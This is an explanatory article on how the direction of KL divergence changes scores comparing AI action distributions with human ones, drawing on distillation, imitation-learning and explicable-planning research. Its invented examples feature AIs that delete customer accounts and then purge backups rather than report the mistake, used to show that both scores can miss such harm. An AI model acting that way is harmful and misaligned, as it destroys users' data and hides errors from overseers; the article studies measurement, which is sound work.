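# Direction of KL divergence when scoring AI behaviour against human behaviour

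## What is compared when an AI's actions are scored against human actions?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If one distribution describes what people do in a situation and the other describes what an AI system does in the same situation, the KL divergence between them can score how closely the AI's behaviour matches human behaviour. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions in the formula, so there are two possible scores, and they can rank two AI systems differently.

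Researchers want such a score to test whether an AI behaves like a person and to flag actions that a person would be unlikely to take. Developers also want it to keep an AI near behaviour that people already accept. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an instruction-following language model from OpenAI. Its training objective reduces the reward by a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy.

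### Policies and action distributions

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*), defines a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each possible action. A state is roughly the situation the actor faces. The human policy is the set of probabilities with which a chosen group of humans takes each action in a given situation, and the AI policy is the same for the AI system.

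In a given situation, a policy assigns each possible action a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. They form the policy's action distribution, and the distribution's support is the set of actions with probability above zero. To compare an AI's distribution with a human's, the analyst has to define both over the same list of actions. For a language model, an action might be a single token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole command sent to a computer. A person at a keyboard does neither in quite the same form, so the analyst first has to translate the records of both into common terms.

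In an invented example, a human or an AI is clearing space on an office's shared drive and finds a folder of old files with no owner's name on it. The two possible actions are to ask before deleting the folder or to delete it straight away. Humans ask with probability 0.9 and delete with probability 0.1. The AI asks with probability 0.6 and deletes with probability 0.4.

### From surprisal to KL divergence

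The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability an observer assigned to it. An event the observer thought certain has a surprisal of zero, and less probable events have more. The surprisals of two independent events add. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is the surprisal of an event with a probability of about 0.37. For an observer who knows the human policy in the example, asking has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and deleting has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats.

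Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's outcomes to an observer who knows that distribution. For the human policy it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. It is above zero because humans in the example do not always do the same thing.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when outcomes come from one distribution and expectations from another. Suppose the observer watches humans but expects them to act like the AI. Asking now has a surprisal of −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats and deleting −ln 0.4 = 0.916 nats. Humans still ask nine times in ten, so the cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 0.551 nats.

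The KL divergence is the gap between the two averages, 0.551 − 0.325 = 0.226 nats. Writing p(a) for the human probability of an action and q(a) for the AI's, the usual formula is

KL(human‖AI) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

with the sum running over all actions. The two routes agree because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms: ln(p/q) is the surprisal under the AI policy minus the surprisal under the human policy, and the formula averages that difference over human actions. Cross-entropy therefore always equals entropy plus KL divergence. It also follows that KL divergence is an average of extra surprisal, the part that comes from holding the wrong expectations.

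Applying the formula directly gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139. The second term is negative because humans delete less often than the AI does. Negative terms can never outweigh the positive ones. Lambert uses data compression to explain why in *Q&A 2*, a set of course notes on training language models from human feedback. Entropy is the shortest average length that any code can achieve for messages from a given source. Cross-entropy is the average length of those messages under a code built for some other source, so it can never fall below entropy.

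There is also a direct proof that the KL divergence is never negative, which Amos uses to stop rounding errors from swamping the result when two distributions are nearly equal. Adding q(a) − p(a) to each term of the sum leaves the total unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Each term then equals p(a) × (eˢ − 1 − s), where s is ln[q(a)/p(a)]. Since eˢ is never less than 1 + s, every term is zero or positive. In the example, the terms 0.365 and −0.139 become 0.065 and 0.161, and the sum is still 0.226. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

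### Two orders, two values

Now suppose the AI acts and the observer expects human behaviour. The AI deletes four times in ten, and each deletion has a surprisal of 2.303 nats to this observer, so the cross-entropy rises to 0.984 nats. Subtracting the AI policy's entropy of 0.673 nats gives a KL(AI‖human) of 0.311 nats, compared with 0.226 nats for KL(human‖AI).

Neither order always gives the larger KL divergence. If the humans and the AI swapped policies, the two values would swap too. Some pairs of policies give the same value in both orders. For example, if one policy assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two actions and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.758 nats in either order.

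The order of the policies in the KL divergence can change which of two AIs scores as more human-like. If a second AI deletes the folder once in a thousand times, its KL(human‖AI) is 0.367 nats, worse than the first AI's 0.226, but its KL(AI‖human) is 0.100 nats, better than the first AI's 0.311.

For this reason "distance" is a misleading word for KL divergence, although people use it. Lambert reports that teams who train language models say "KL distance" as shorthand for how much a model has changed. He corrects his own use of the phrase because a true distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. KL divergence has neither property. "Directed divergence" is a more accurate name, and one of those the measure has carried since S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler introduced it for the statistical problem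 of telling populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*.

### Forward and reverse

From here on, forward KL means KL(human‖AI), the average over human actions of ln(human probability / AI probability). Reverse KL means KL(AI‖human), the average over AI actions of ln(AI probability / human probability).

This follows the more common usage in machine learning. Amos calls the divergence forward when the fixed reference distribution comes first and the distribution being adjusted comes second. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training image generators on people's preferences, likewise puts the target first in forward KL and the model first in reverse KL. Scoring finished behaviour does not involve adjusting a distribution, but the human policy still serves as the fixed reference. *Future-KL Regularized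 GRPO* (2026), which concerns training language models to do mathematics, applies the same names to two policies. It explains that forward KL penalises a policy for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, while reverse KL discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference.

Other literatures use the names the other way round. *Expectation-propagation for Bayesian empirical likelihood inference* (Ng, Yu and Bondell, 2025) approximates a posterior, the distribution a statistician should believe for an unknown quantity after seeing the data. It writes the divergence with the true posterior first and the approximation second, which is the forward order in the convention above, and calls it "the reverse KL divergence". *Machine Learning Econometrics* (2020) does the same. The best-known way to approximate a posterior averages over the approximation, so statisticians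 in that tradition treat putting the approximation first as plain KL divergence and the opposite order as the reverse.

Nicknames for the two directions are also used inconsistently. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) lists "M-projection" and "zero avoiding" for forward KL and "I-projection" for reverse KL. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same formula for forward KL but calls it "zero-forcing". By the older text's account, that name would suit reverse KL, which requires the approximation to be zero wherever the target is zero.

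The direction of a KL divergence depends on whose actions the formula averages over. In a correctly written formula, that distribution is also the numerator of the fraction. Lambert describes a slide from his own course on training a small "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The slide showed the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which looks like forward KL with the teacher as reference. But the student had produced the tokens on which the difference was taken, so it was an estimate of the reverse KL with its sign flipped.

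### More than one situation

The example has a single situation, but a real comparison averages the score over many. Amos notes that in the student-and-teacher case, these situations may come from a stored dataset or from the student's own runs. The same choice arises when comparing an AI with humans, and it matters because an AI that acts oddly early on will often end up in situations that no human got into.

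When one action leads to the next, the natural unit is the episode, a complete run such as one game of chess or one finished task. Lambert warns against confusing a policy, which gives probabilities for one step, with the distribution over whole episodes, which also depends on the starting state and how the environment responds. The total KL is the KL divergence between two episode distributions. If humans and the AI start from the same place and face the same environment, these factors cancel inside the logarithm, and the total KL is the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over the episodes of whichever comes first in the divergence. Forward total KL therefore scores the AI in situations that humans reach, and reverse total KL in situations that the AI reaches.

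### Which human behaviour?

So far "the human policy" has been a pair of numbers, with no explanation of whose behaviour they describe. "Human behaviour" can mean at least three things, and each requires different numbers.

The human policy can mean the policy of a population. Probabilities of 0.9 for asking about an unclaimed folder and 0.1 for deleting it without asking might describe an office where everyone deletes one time in ten, or an office of ten people where nine always ask and one always deletes. The population policy is the same in both, but in the second office an AI that matched it perfectly would sometimes ask and sometimes delete, which no one who works there does.

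The human policy can be that of one trusted person, such as an administrator who never deletes a folder without asking. A policy is trusted when the humans it describes can be relied on never to take the actions one wants to prevent, so those actions have zero probability under it. The trusted person need not be typical, and is usually chosen because they are not.

The human distribution can also be people's forecast of what the AI will do, which may differ from what they do themselves. For example, staff who sometimes delete folders on a whim may still expect office software to ask first nearly every time.

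Suppose the staff expect the AI to ask with probability 0.99. The table shows how the first AI, which deletes with probability 0.4, scores against each of the three.

| What fills the human slot | Asks | Deletes | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of the population | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| Policy of the trusted administrator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.511 | infinite |
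| What staff expect of the AI | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.459 | 1.175 |

The AI behaves the same way in every row. The infinite entry arises because the AI sometimes takes an action to which the administrator assigns zero probability, so the formula divides by zero. Forward KL can also be infinite, when the AI's support leaves out something that humans do. Han and colleagues state that the model's support must contain the target's for the value to be finite.

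The right order of arguments depends on which row is meant. A researcher who asks whether an AI could pass for an ordinary office worker needs the population's policy. Someone who wants to keep the AI from destroying files needs the administrator's policy, and someone who asks whether the AI will startle its users needs to know what those users expect. Each comparison also needs different data. Logs of what staff did with old folders give an estimate of the population's policy. To get a trusted policy from the same logs, someone first has to decide whom to trust. The logs contain no forecasts, so the only way to learn what people expect of the AI is to ask them.

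## What does each direction penalise, and by how much?

An action with human probability p and AI probability q adds p ln(p/q) to forward KL and q ln(q/p) to reverse KL. The two log ratios differ only in sign, but forward KL weights the ratio by p and reverse KL weights it by q. If humans often ask for a receipt and the AI hardly ever does, the ratio gets a large weight in forward KL and a small one in reverse KL. If the AI often deletes accounts and humans hardly ever do, the large weight is in reverse KL.

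Much of the recent work on the two directions concerns distillation, the training of a student language model on a teacher's probabilities. The teacher plays the role that humans play here, and researchers can read both sets of probabilities exactly. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes forward KL as giving more weight to the tokens the teacher favours, and reverse KL to those the student favours. Han and colleagues add that the parts of the target distribution that the model rarely samples therefore contribute little to reverse KL.

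*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) describes the contrast in terms of samples. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from demonstrations. Lowering forward KL means making the demonstrated actions more probable under the machine's policy. Lowering reverse KL means reducing the average "discrimination information" of the machine's own actions, which is Kullback and Leibler's term for the evidence that an action came from one source and not the other.

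### One request, three AIs

In another invented example, a customer asks a company for a refund. Human staff grant it with probability 0.60, ask for a receipt with probability 0.30 and escalate the request to a manager with probability 0.0999. With probability 0.0001 they delete the customer's account, perhaps by accident.

Three AI systems do the same job. The Narrow AI refunds nearly everyone. The Reckless AI copies the human policy 80% of the time and otherwise deletes the account. The Lapsing AI copies the human policy 99% of the time and otherwise deletes the account.

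| | Humans | Narrow AI | Reckless AI | Lapsing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.6000 | 0.9700 | 0.4800 | 0.5940 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.3000 | 0.0200 | 0.2400 | 0.2970 |
| Escalate | 0.0999 | 0.0099 | 0.0799 | 0.0989 |
| Delete the account | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.2001 | 0.0101 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.755 | 0.222 | 0.0096 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.389 | 1.342 | 0.037 |

The Narrow AI is more than three times as far from the humans as the Reckless AI under forward KL. Reverse KL switches their order, with the Reckless AI more than three times as far away as the Narrow AI. The Lapsing AI scores best in both directions, although it deletes accounts about a hundred times as often as people do.

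The raw terms don't reliably show which action is responsible for a score. In the Narrow AI's forward KL, refunds contribute 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.97) = −0.288, so giving too many refunds appears to reduce the penalty. Amos's rearrangement adds q − p to every forward term, which removes the negative terms. Adding p − q does the same for reverse KL, so each term in either direction can be read as a penalty.

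| Charge for (nats) | Narrow AI, forward | Narrow AI, reverse | Reckless AI, forward | Reckless AI, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.532 | 0.226 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Escalate | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Delete the account | 0 | 0 | 0.199 | 1.321 |
| Total | 0.755 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 1.342 |

In both directions, most of the Narrow AI's penalty comes from the receipts it fails to ask for, but the penalty is more than twice as large in forward KL. Nearly all of the Reckless AI's penalty comes from deletions, and the penalty for deletions is between six and seven times as large in reverse KL as in forward KL.

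The rearranged terms also give general approximations for the penalties. If humans take an action with probability p and the AI takes it with a probability q near zero, reverse KL penalises the omission by about p, and never by more than p. Forward KL penalises it by about p × [ln(p/q) − 1], which has no upper limit as q shrinks. If instead the AI takes an action with probability q and humans take it with a probability p near zero, forward KL penalises the excess by about q, and never by more than q. Reverse KL penalises it by about q × [ln(q/p) − 1], which has no upper limit as p shrinks.

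A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as refunding or asking for a receipt. In machine learning, forward KL is called "mode-covering" or "mass-covering", because the AI can only get a low score by giving some probability to everything humans commonly do. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking", because the AI can get a fairly low score by settling on one mode. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher's modes (here, the humans') don't count towards reverse KL if the student (the AI) never visits them.

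Even when an action's raw term is zero, its probability affects the total divergence, because probabilities add up to one and a change to one action must change others. Some accounts therefore overstate what each direction leaves unpenalised. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns the training of image generators, says that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that forward KL places "zero penalty" on probability the model gives to things absent from the data. Both claims are correct for the raw term of the action in question but not for the total. For example, an AI that refunded every customer would have three raw terms of zero in its reverse KL, but the refund term, and therefore the total, would be ln(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats.

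These indirect penalties have simple formulas. If the AI never takes a set of actions that humans take with total probability m, and keeps the rest in human proportions, its reverse KL is −ln(1 − m). If it assigns probability ε to actions that humans never take, and copies humans the rest of the time, its forward KL is −ln(1 − ε). For small m or ε, these penalties are roughly m and ε.

### When a probability reaches zero

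A zero in the denominator makes either score infinite, however rare the action. For example, human staff might delete an account in one of every 10,000 requests, while an AI copies them in every other respect but never deletes an account. The AI's reverse KL would be 0.0001 nats, but its forward KL would be infinite, even though most employers would prefer it to the human staff.

A probability just above zero can receive a small penalty, even though a probability of exactly zero receives an infinite one. If the same AI deleted an account once in a trillion requests, its forward KL would be about 0.0017 nats. The ratio p/q grows without limit as q falls, which *An Introduction to Variational Inference* gives as the reason for the name "zero avoiding". But the formula takes the logarithm of that ratio and multiplies it by p, and both operations make the penalty much smaller than the ratio.

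For a common action, the weight is larger and the penalty builds up sooner. If an AI asked for a receipt once in a million requests, the forward KL penalty would be about 3.5 nats. Each further tenfold drop in that rate would add 0.3 × ln 10, or 0.69 nats.

Exact zeros arise in practice because, although the last layer of a language model gives every token some probability, people often cut off the unlikely tokens when generating text. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, set that total at 0.95 when they have models answer mathematics problems. This cut removes at most 5% of the probability, so the reverse KL between the model after the cut and the same model before it is at most −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats per token. The forward KL is infinite wherever the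 cut removes any token.

### The price of a rare action

The Lapsing AI scores well on reverse KL, even though that direction penalises deletions more, because it still deletes rarely. When p is small, raising an action from human probability p to AI probability q adds about q ln(q/p) to reverse KL. The Lapsing AI raises the probability of deletion to 0.0101, which is 101 times the human probability. The natural log of 101 is 4.6, but it is multiplied by only 0.0101, so the penalty is 0.047 nats.

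The estimate is slightly high because it leaves out the other actions. The AI takes each of them less often than humans do, so their terms are negative. They add up to about −q, and including them gives the exact value of 0.037. In the table below, the AI's probability of deletion varies, while the other three actions stay in the same proportions to each other as for humans.

| AI's probability of deletion | Estimate q ln(q/p) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
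|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.596 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 4.259 | 3.912 | 0.692 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, q rises five-hundredfold, while the log ratio rises less than fourfold, from 2.3 to 8.5. Most of the change in reverse KL therefore comes from how often the AI deletes accounts. How rarely humans do so matters less because it enters only through the logarithm. If humans deleted one account in ten million instead of one in ten thousand, the Lapsing AI's reverse KL would rise from 0.037 to 0.105. Its forward KL would hardly move, from 0.0096 to 0.0100, because it depends almost entirely on the AI putting about 1% of its probability on something humans scarcely do. Forward KL would be about the same if that 1% went to a harmless behaviour that is just as rare among humans, such as sending customers a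 poem.

The same arithmetic gives the deletion rate that each direction penalises as much as narrowness. An AI that copies humans except for some extra deletions would have to delete the account in about 7% of requests for its reverse KL to reach the Narrow AI's 0.389, and in about 53% for its forward KL to reach the Narrow AI's 0.755. The Narrow AI deletes no more accounts than people do. Neither formula accounts for how much harm a deletion does, so the Lapsing AI's good scores are not evidence that it is safe.

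### What models do when trained on each score

Training a model to lower each score is a practical check on this account, because the model will drift towards whatever that score penalises lightly. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems, using each direction in turn. The small model was 2.45 percentage points more accurate on average with reverse KL than with forward KL. In one comparison on a set of 500 problems, its accuracy was 42.65% with reverse KL and 34.31% with forward KL.

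But when training ran over long answers, reverse KL drove the students' entropy close to zero, so they gave nearly all their probability to one continuation at each step. They also lost their advantage when scored on the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, a measure that rewards variety. On that measure, reverse KL nearly matched forward KL after training on short answers and fell below it after training on long ones.

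Piskorz and colleagues used other models and tasks, and got the opposite result for accuracy. Students trained with forward KL reached 71–73% in every configuration, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. They too found that forward KL brought larger gains in the chance of at least one right attempt, so in both studies, forward KL did more to preserve the range of the teacher's behaviour.

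Piskorz and colleagues also derive formulas that help to explain the loss of range. The formulas give how strongly each direction pushes an action's raw score up or down during training. The model computes the action's probability from this score. The push is p − q in forward KL. In reverse KL, its size is q multiplied by the difference between ln(q/p) and the reverse KL summed over all actions.

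The push on the Narrow AI to ask for a receipt more often is 0.28 in forward KL and 0.062 in reverse KL. If its probability of asking falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the probability of a refund rises by the same amount, the push rises to 0.30 in forward KL and drops to 0.0016 in reverse KL. Once a model has nearly stopped doing something, its reverse KL barely changes when it does that thing slightly more or less often, so training on reverse KL does little to restore the behaviour.

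### Episodes of many steps

A refund request may take several steps, and the early steps determine which situations come later. The chain rule for KL divergence splits an episode's total KL into contributions from each step.

An episode's probability is that of the opening situation multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for the action taken and the environment's probability for the situation that follows. In the ratio of the human probability to the AI's, the shared factors cancel, and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum of terms ln(p/q), one for each step. Averaging these over human episodes gives

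total KL(human‖AI) = Σₜ E[sₜ from human episodes] KL(human‖AI at sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t and E stands for the average over the situations named in the brackets. The same steps with the policies swapped give

total KL(AI‖human) = Σₜ E[sₜ from AI episodes] KL(AI‖human at sₜ).

Zhao and colleagues derive both equations for text, where a situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Nothing intervenes between one token and the next, so there is no environment to cancel. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey written largely with robots in mind, gives the condition for the more general case, which is that the learner and demonstrator have equivalent bodies, so that the same action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. Customer service could break this condition if customers who know they are writing to a machine answer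 the same message differently. The environment's factors would then no longer cancel, and the total KL would include a contribution from the customers' behaviour as well as the AI's.

The two equations count different situations. Adding a second step to the refund example shows how much this matters. After an account deletion, a staff member can report the mistake or purge the backup copy. Humans report with probability 0.99 and purge with probability 0.01, while the Reckless AI reports with probability 0.10 and purges with probability 0.90. In every other second-step situation, the Reckless AI behaves as humans do.

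At that one step, the forward KL is 2.225 nats and the reverse KL is 3.821. Humans reach the situation in 0.01% of episodes, so total forward KL rises by 0.0001 × 2.225, or 0.0002 nats. The AI reaches it in about 20% of episodes, so total reverse KL rises by 0.2001 × 3.821, or 0.764 nats.

The Narrow AI goes wrong after asking for a receipt. When the customer sends a valid one, humans pay with probability 0.99 and the Narrow AI pays with probability 0.10. If they don't pay, they refuse. The two KL divergences at this step are again 2.225 and 3.821, but this time humans reach the situation more often than the AI, in 30% of episodes compared with 2%.

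| | Forward KL, first step | Total forward KL | Reverse KL, first step | Total reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless AI, which then purges backups | 0.222 | 0.223 | 1.342 | 2.107 |
| Narrow AI, which then rejects valid receipts | 0.755 | 1.423 | 0.389 | 0.465 |

An AI that purges backups after a deletion gets almost the same total forward KL as one that admits the deletion. Rejecting valid receipts adds little to an AI's total reverse KL if the AI seldom asks for receipts.

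When only humans or only the AI ever enter a situation, the KL direction weighted by the other's behaviour gives that situation zero weight. If humans never deleted accounts, nothing the AI did after a deletion could change its total forward KL. Its total reverse KL would already be infinite because of the deletion, so the purge could not raise it. Likewise, if the Narrow AI never asked for receipts, its total forward KL would already be infinite, and its treatment of receipts would not affect its total reverse KL until customers began to send them unasked.

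Early work on self-driving cars ran into the same problem. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes how Pomerleau trained a neural network in the 1980s on pairs of camera images and human steering angles. A car trained this way can soon leave the road, even if it closely matches the human driver in the recorded situations, because small steering errors add up and carry it to positions the driver never reached. Pomerleau advised including examples in which the driver returns to the centre of the road after a mistake.

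Both Zhao and colleagues and Piskorz and colleagues point out that the direction of the per-step KL and the source of the situations are separate choices. An analyst can therefore use any of four scores, including the two that the chain rule produces. Computing the forward KL at each step but averaging over the situations the Reckless AI reaches gives 0.222 + 0.2001 × 2.225, or 0.667 nats. This is three times the AI's total forward KL, and it reflects the purged backups. It is not a total KL in either direction, so results about divergences between whole episodes do not automatically apply to it.

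In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, changing the source of the situations had little effect on students trained with forward KL and considerably more on those trained with reverse KL. That result is about how well the students learned. A finished AI's forward score can still depend heavily on the situations chosen, as in the increase from 0.223 to 0.667.

Any score computed in the AI's own situations requires human probabilities for those situations, which records of human work may not provide. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) face this problem in *InverseRLignment* when they try to train a language model on reverse KL from demonstrations, because they do not know how likely the demonstrator would have been to give the model's responses.

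Researchers also differ on whether to sum the divergence over steps, as Zhao and colleagues do, or to divide that sum by the length of the response, as Piskorz and colleagues do. Dividing makes long and short episodes comparable, but it dilutes a single bad step. Suppose an AI handles 99 requests exactly as humans would and one as the Reckless AI would. Its total reverse KL is 1.342 nats and its average is 0.013. An AI that deletes accounts no more often than people do, but gives a refund with probability 68% instead of 60% on each request, has about the same average.

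## Which direction measures a person's surprise at the AI?

People feel surprise when something happens that they thought unlikely. A measure of their surprise at an AI must therefore combine the person's expectations with the AI's actions. Suppose someone expects the AI to act as humans do. To this person, an action a has a surprisal of −ln p(a), where p is the human policy. The AI takes the action with probability q(a), so the person's average surprisal is

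Σ q(a) [−ln p(a)] = Σ q(a) [−ln q(a)] + Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)].

The right-hand side is the AI's entropy plus reverse KL, so reverse KL is the part of the person's surprisal that comes from expecting the AI to behave like a human.

Forward KL applies to the opposite case, where humans act and the observer expects them to behave like the AI. The observer's average surprisal is then the human entropy plus forward KL. A language model is in this position when it predicts human-written text, because it uses the same probabilities to predict the next token as to write one. In the refund example, the human entropy is 0.899 nats. An observer who expected human staff to act like the Narrow AI, which refunds nearly everyone, would have an average surprisal of 0.899 + 0.755 = 1.654 nats. For the Reckless AI, which deletes one account in five, the average would be 0.899 + 0.222 = 1.121 nats.

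Forward KL is the average surprisal of human behaviour under the AI's distribution, minus the human entropy. That entropy is the same whichever AI is being tested, so forward KL always ranks AIs in the same order as the average surprisal. Reverse KL is the average surprisal of the AI's behaviour under the human distribution, minus the AI's entropy. Because the AI's entropy varies from one AI to the next, reverse KL can rank two AIs differently from their average surprisal.

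### An AI can be less surprising than a person

To someone who expects human behaviour in the refund example, a refund has a surprisal of 0.511 nats, a request for a receipt 1.204, an escalation 2.304 and a deleted account 9.210. The last column of the table is the average of these values, weighted by how often each AI takes each action.

| Who handles the request | Entropy | Reverse KL | Average surprisal |
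|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that always refunds | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Narrow AI | 0.154 | 0.389 | 0.543 |
| Another human | 0.899 | 0 | 0.899 |
| Lapsing AI | 0.945 | 0.037 | 0.982 |
| Reckless AI | 1.219 | 1.342 | 2.561 |

The Narrow AI causes less surprise than another human does, although the other human has a reverse KL of zero. The AI that always refunds has a higher reverse KL than the Narrow AI, yet it causes the least surprise possible. Average surprisal is a weighted average of four fixed numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one. This happens when an AI always takes the most common human action.

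Reverse KL does measure how quickly an observer could tell the AI from a human. Each request handled by the Narrow AI gives someone who knows both policies an average of 0.389 nats of evidence that they are not dealing with a human. After ten requests, the average total is 3.9 nats, or odds of about 49 to 1. No single response need surprise the observer, because each refund in a run of ten is unremarkable by itself and only the run looks odd.

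An average also doesn't show how unevenly surprise is spread across users. The Lapsing AI's average is only 0.083 nats above another human's, but about one customer in a hundred has their account deleted, which has a surprisal of 9.2 nats. To know how often the AI will shock its users, an evaluator should also count the high-surprisal actions.

### Do people expect an AI to act like a human?

This assumes that the observer's expectations match the human policy. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested something close to this assumption. They had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Players who expect low numbers from the others have reason to choose low numbers too, so their choices partly reflect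 their expectations.

Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them chose a lower number against the models than against people. Students who chose zero, the number everyone would choose if all players reasoned perfectly, said they expected the models to reason well. Some also expected the models to cooperate, which the researchers had not foreseen. Both models actually chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50.

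The experiment suggests that people have separate expectations for machines and for humans, and that their expectations for machines can be less accurate. But a single number is weak evidence about a whole set of expectations. The models were also GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and the students played in April 2024, so people may expect something different from current systems.

The derivation still works if the observer's forecast of the AI replaces the human policy. The average surprisal becomes the AI's entropy plus KL(AI‖forecast), so the AI is still the first argument. But the ranking of AIs by surprisal can change. Suppose customers expect refund software to be strict, asking for a receipt with probability 0.80, refunding with probability 0.15, escalating with probability 0.0499 and deleting the account with probability 0.0001. The Narrow AI now causes 1.88 nats of surprisal on average, compared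 with 1.51 for an AI that copies human staff perfectly. Under the earlier expectations, the Narrow AI was the less surprising of the two.

#### Explicable planning

Robotics researchers call behaviour "explicable" when it fits an observer's expectations. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precise movements. These may be the best movements for a car with good sensors, but a passenger who imagines a human at the wheel may find them reckless.

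Their method starts with the observer's mental model of the robot, a list of the actions the observer thinks the robot can take, with the conditions, effects and cost of each. A planning program uses this list to generate the plans the observer would expect. The robot then searches for a plan that has a low actual cost and is close to one of the expected plans.

The method measures how close two plans are by the proportion of actions they share, the proportion of causal links they share (cases where one action makes the next possible) and how much the resulting states differ step by step. These measures compare single plans, not probability distributions, so there is no KL direction to choose. However, the method compares the robot's plan only with the nearest expected plan, so other plans that people expect but the robot never uses add nothing to the distance. This gives the method some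 of reverse KL's tolerance for narrow behaviour.

To connect these distances to people's judgements, Kulkarni and colleagues showed 20 licensed drivers simulated plans for a self-driving car and asked them to mark each action as explicable or not. A statistical model fitted to the three distances accounted for about 90% of the variation in the plans' scores, and 75% for a delivery robot. Ten people then judged new driving plans, and on all 13 problems they scored the method's plans higher than the most efficient ones. Nine people judged the delivery robot and also preferred its explicable plans, even though these were less efficient. For example, the robot would carry a drink and an electronic device on separate trips to avoid spilling the drink on the device.

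For the car, the researchers built the mental model partly from a questionnaire about what a self-driving car "should" do. All 20 drivers agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. But this question is about good driving as well as what the car will do. Someone can believe that a car should signal but expect that it won't, so a score based on such answers mixes surprise with disapproval.

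#### Explicable policy search

*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) extends the idea to settings where chance plays a part, and it uses reverse KL explicitly. Its explicability score is minus the KL divergence between the distribution of the AI's episodes and the distribution the observer expects, with the AI's distribution first. The AI learns a policy that earns both a high task reward and a high explicability score, and a weight sets the balance between them.

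They considered scoring each episode only by its probability in the observer's model, but rejected this because an episode should happen about as often as the observer expects, and happening too often is a mismatch just as happening too rarely is. This is the difference between reverse KL and average surprisal. Negative reverse KL equals the AI's entropy minus the observer's average surprisal, so training on it rewards the AI for being varied as well as unsurprising. Without the entropy term, training would favour the AI that always refunds.

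The observer may also be wrong about the environment. In one of Gong and Zhang's examples, someone watching a drone expects it to fly straight because they do not know about a heavy wind. When the observer is wrong in this way, the environment's probabilities do not cancel in the total KL, as they do when both policies face the same world. As a result, the AI gains entropy by going where the results of its actions are more random. Gong and Zhang interpret this as a preference for places where the AI's choices matter less, so that a difference between its policy and the expected one has less effect on what the observer sees.

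The AI has to learn the observer's expectations because they are not written down. People watch pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and choose the one closer to what they expected. The method then fits a function that gives higher values to the more expected clips. This function stands in for both the observer's beliefs about the environment and the policy they expect, which would be much harder to learn separately.

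In a user study by Gong and Zhang, people judged a simulated car on a sleety road when the vehicle ahead slowed suddenly. Of 14 valid participants in the training phase, 12 expected the brakes to slow the car effectively despite the sleet. New participants then rated each of three cars from 1 to 10.

| How the AI was trained | What the car did | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| On task reward and expectations | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 |
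| On expectations only | Braked and stayed in lane, getting dangerously close | 5.9 |
| On task reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 |

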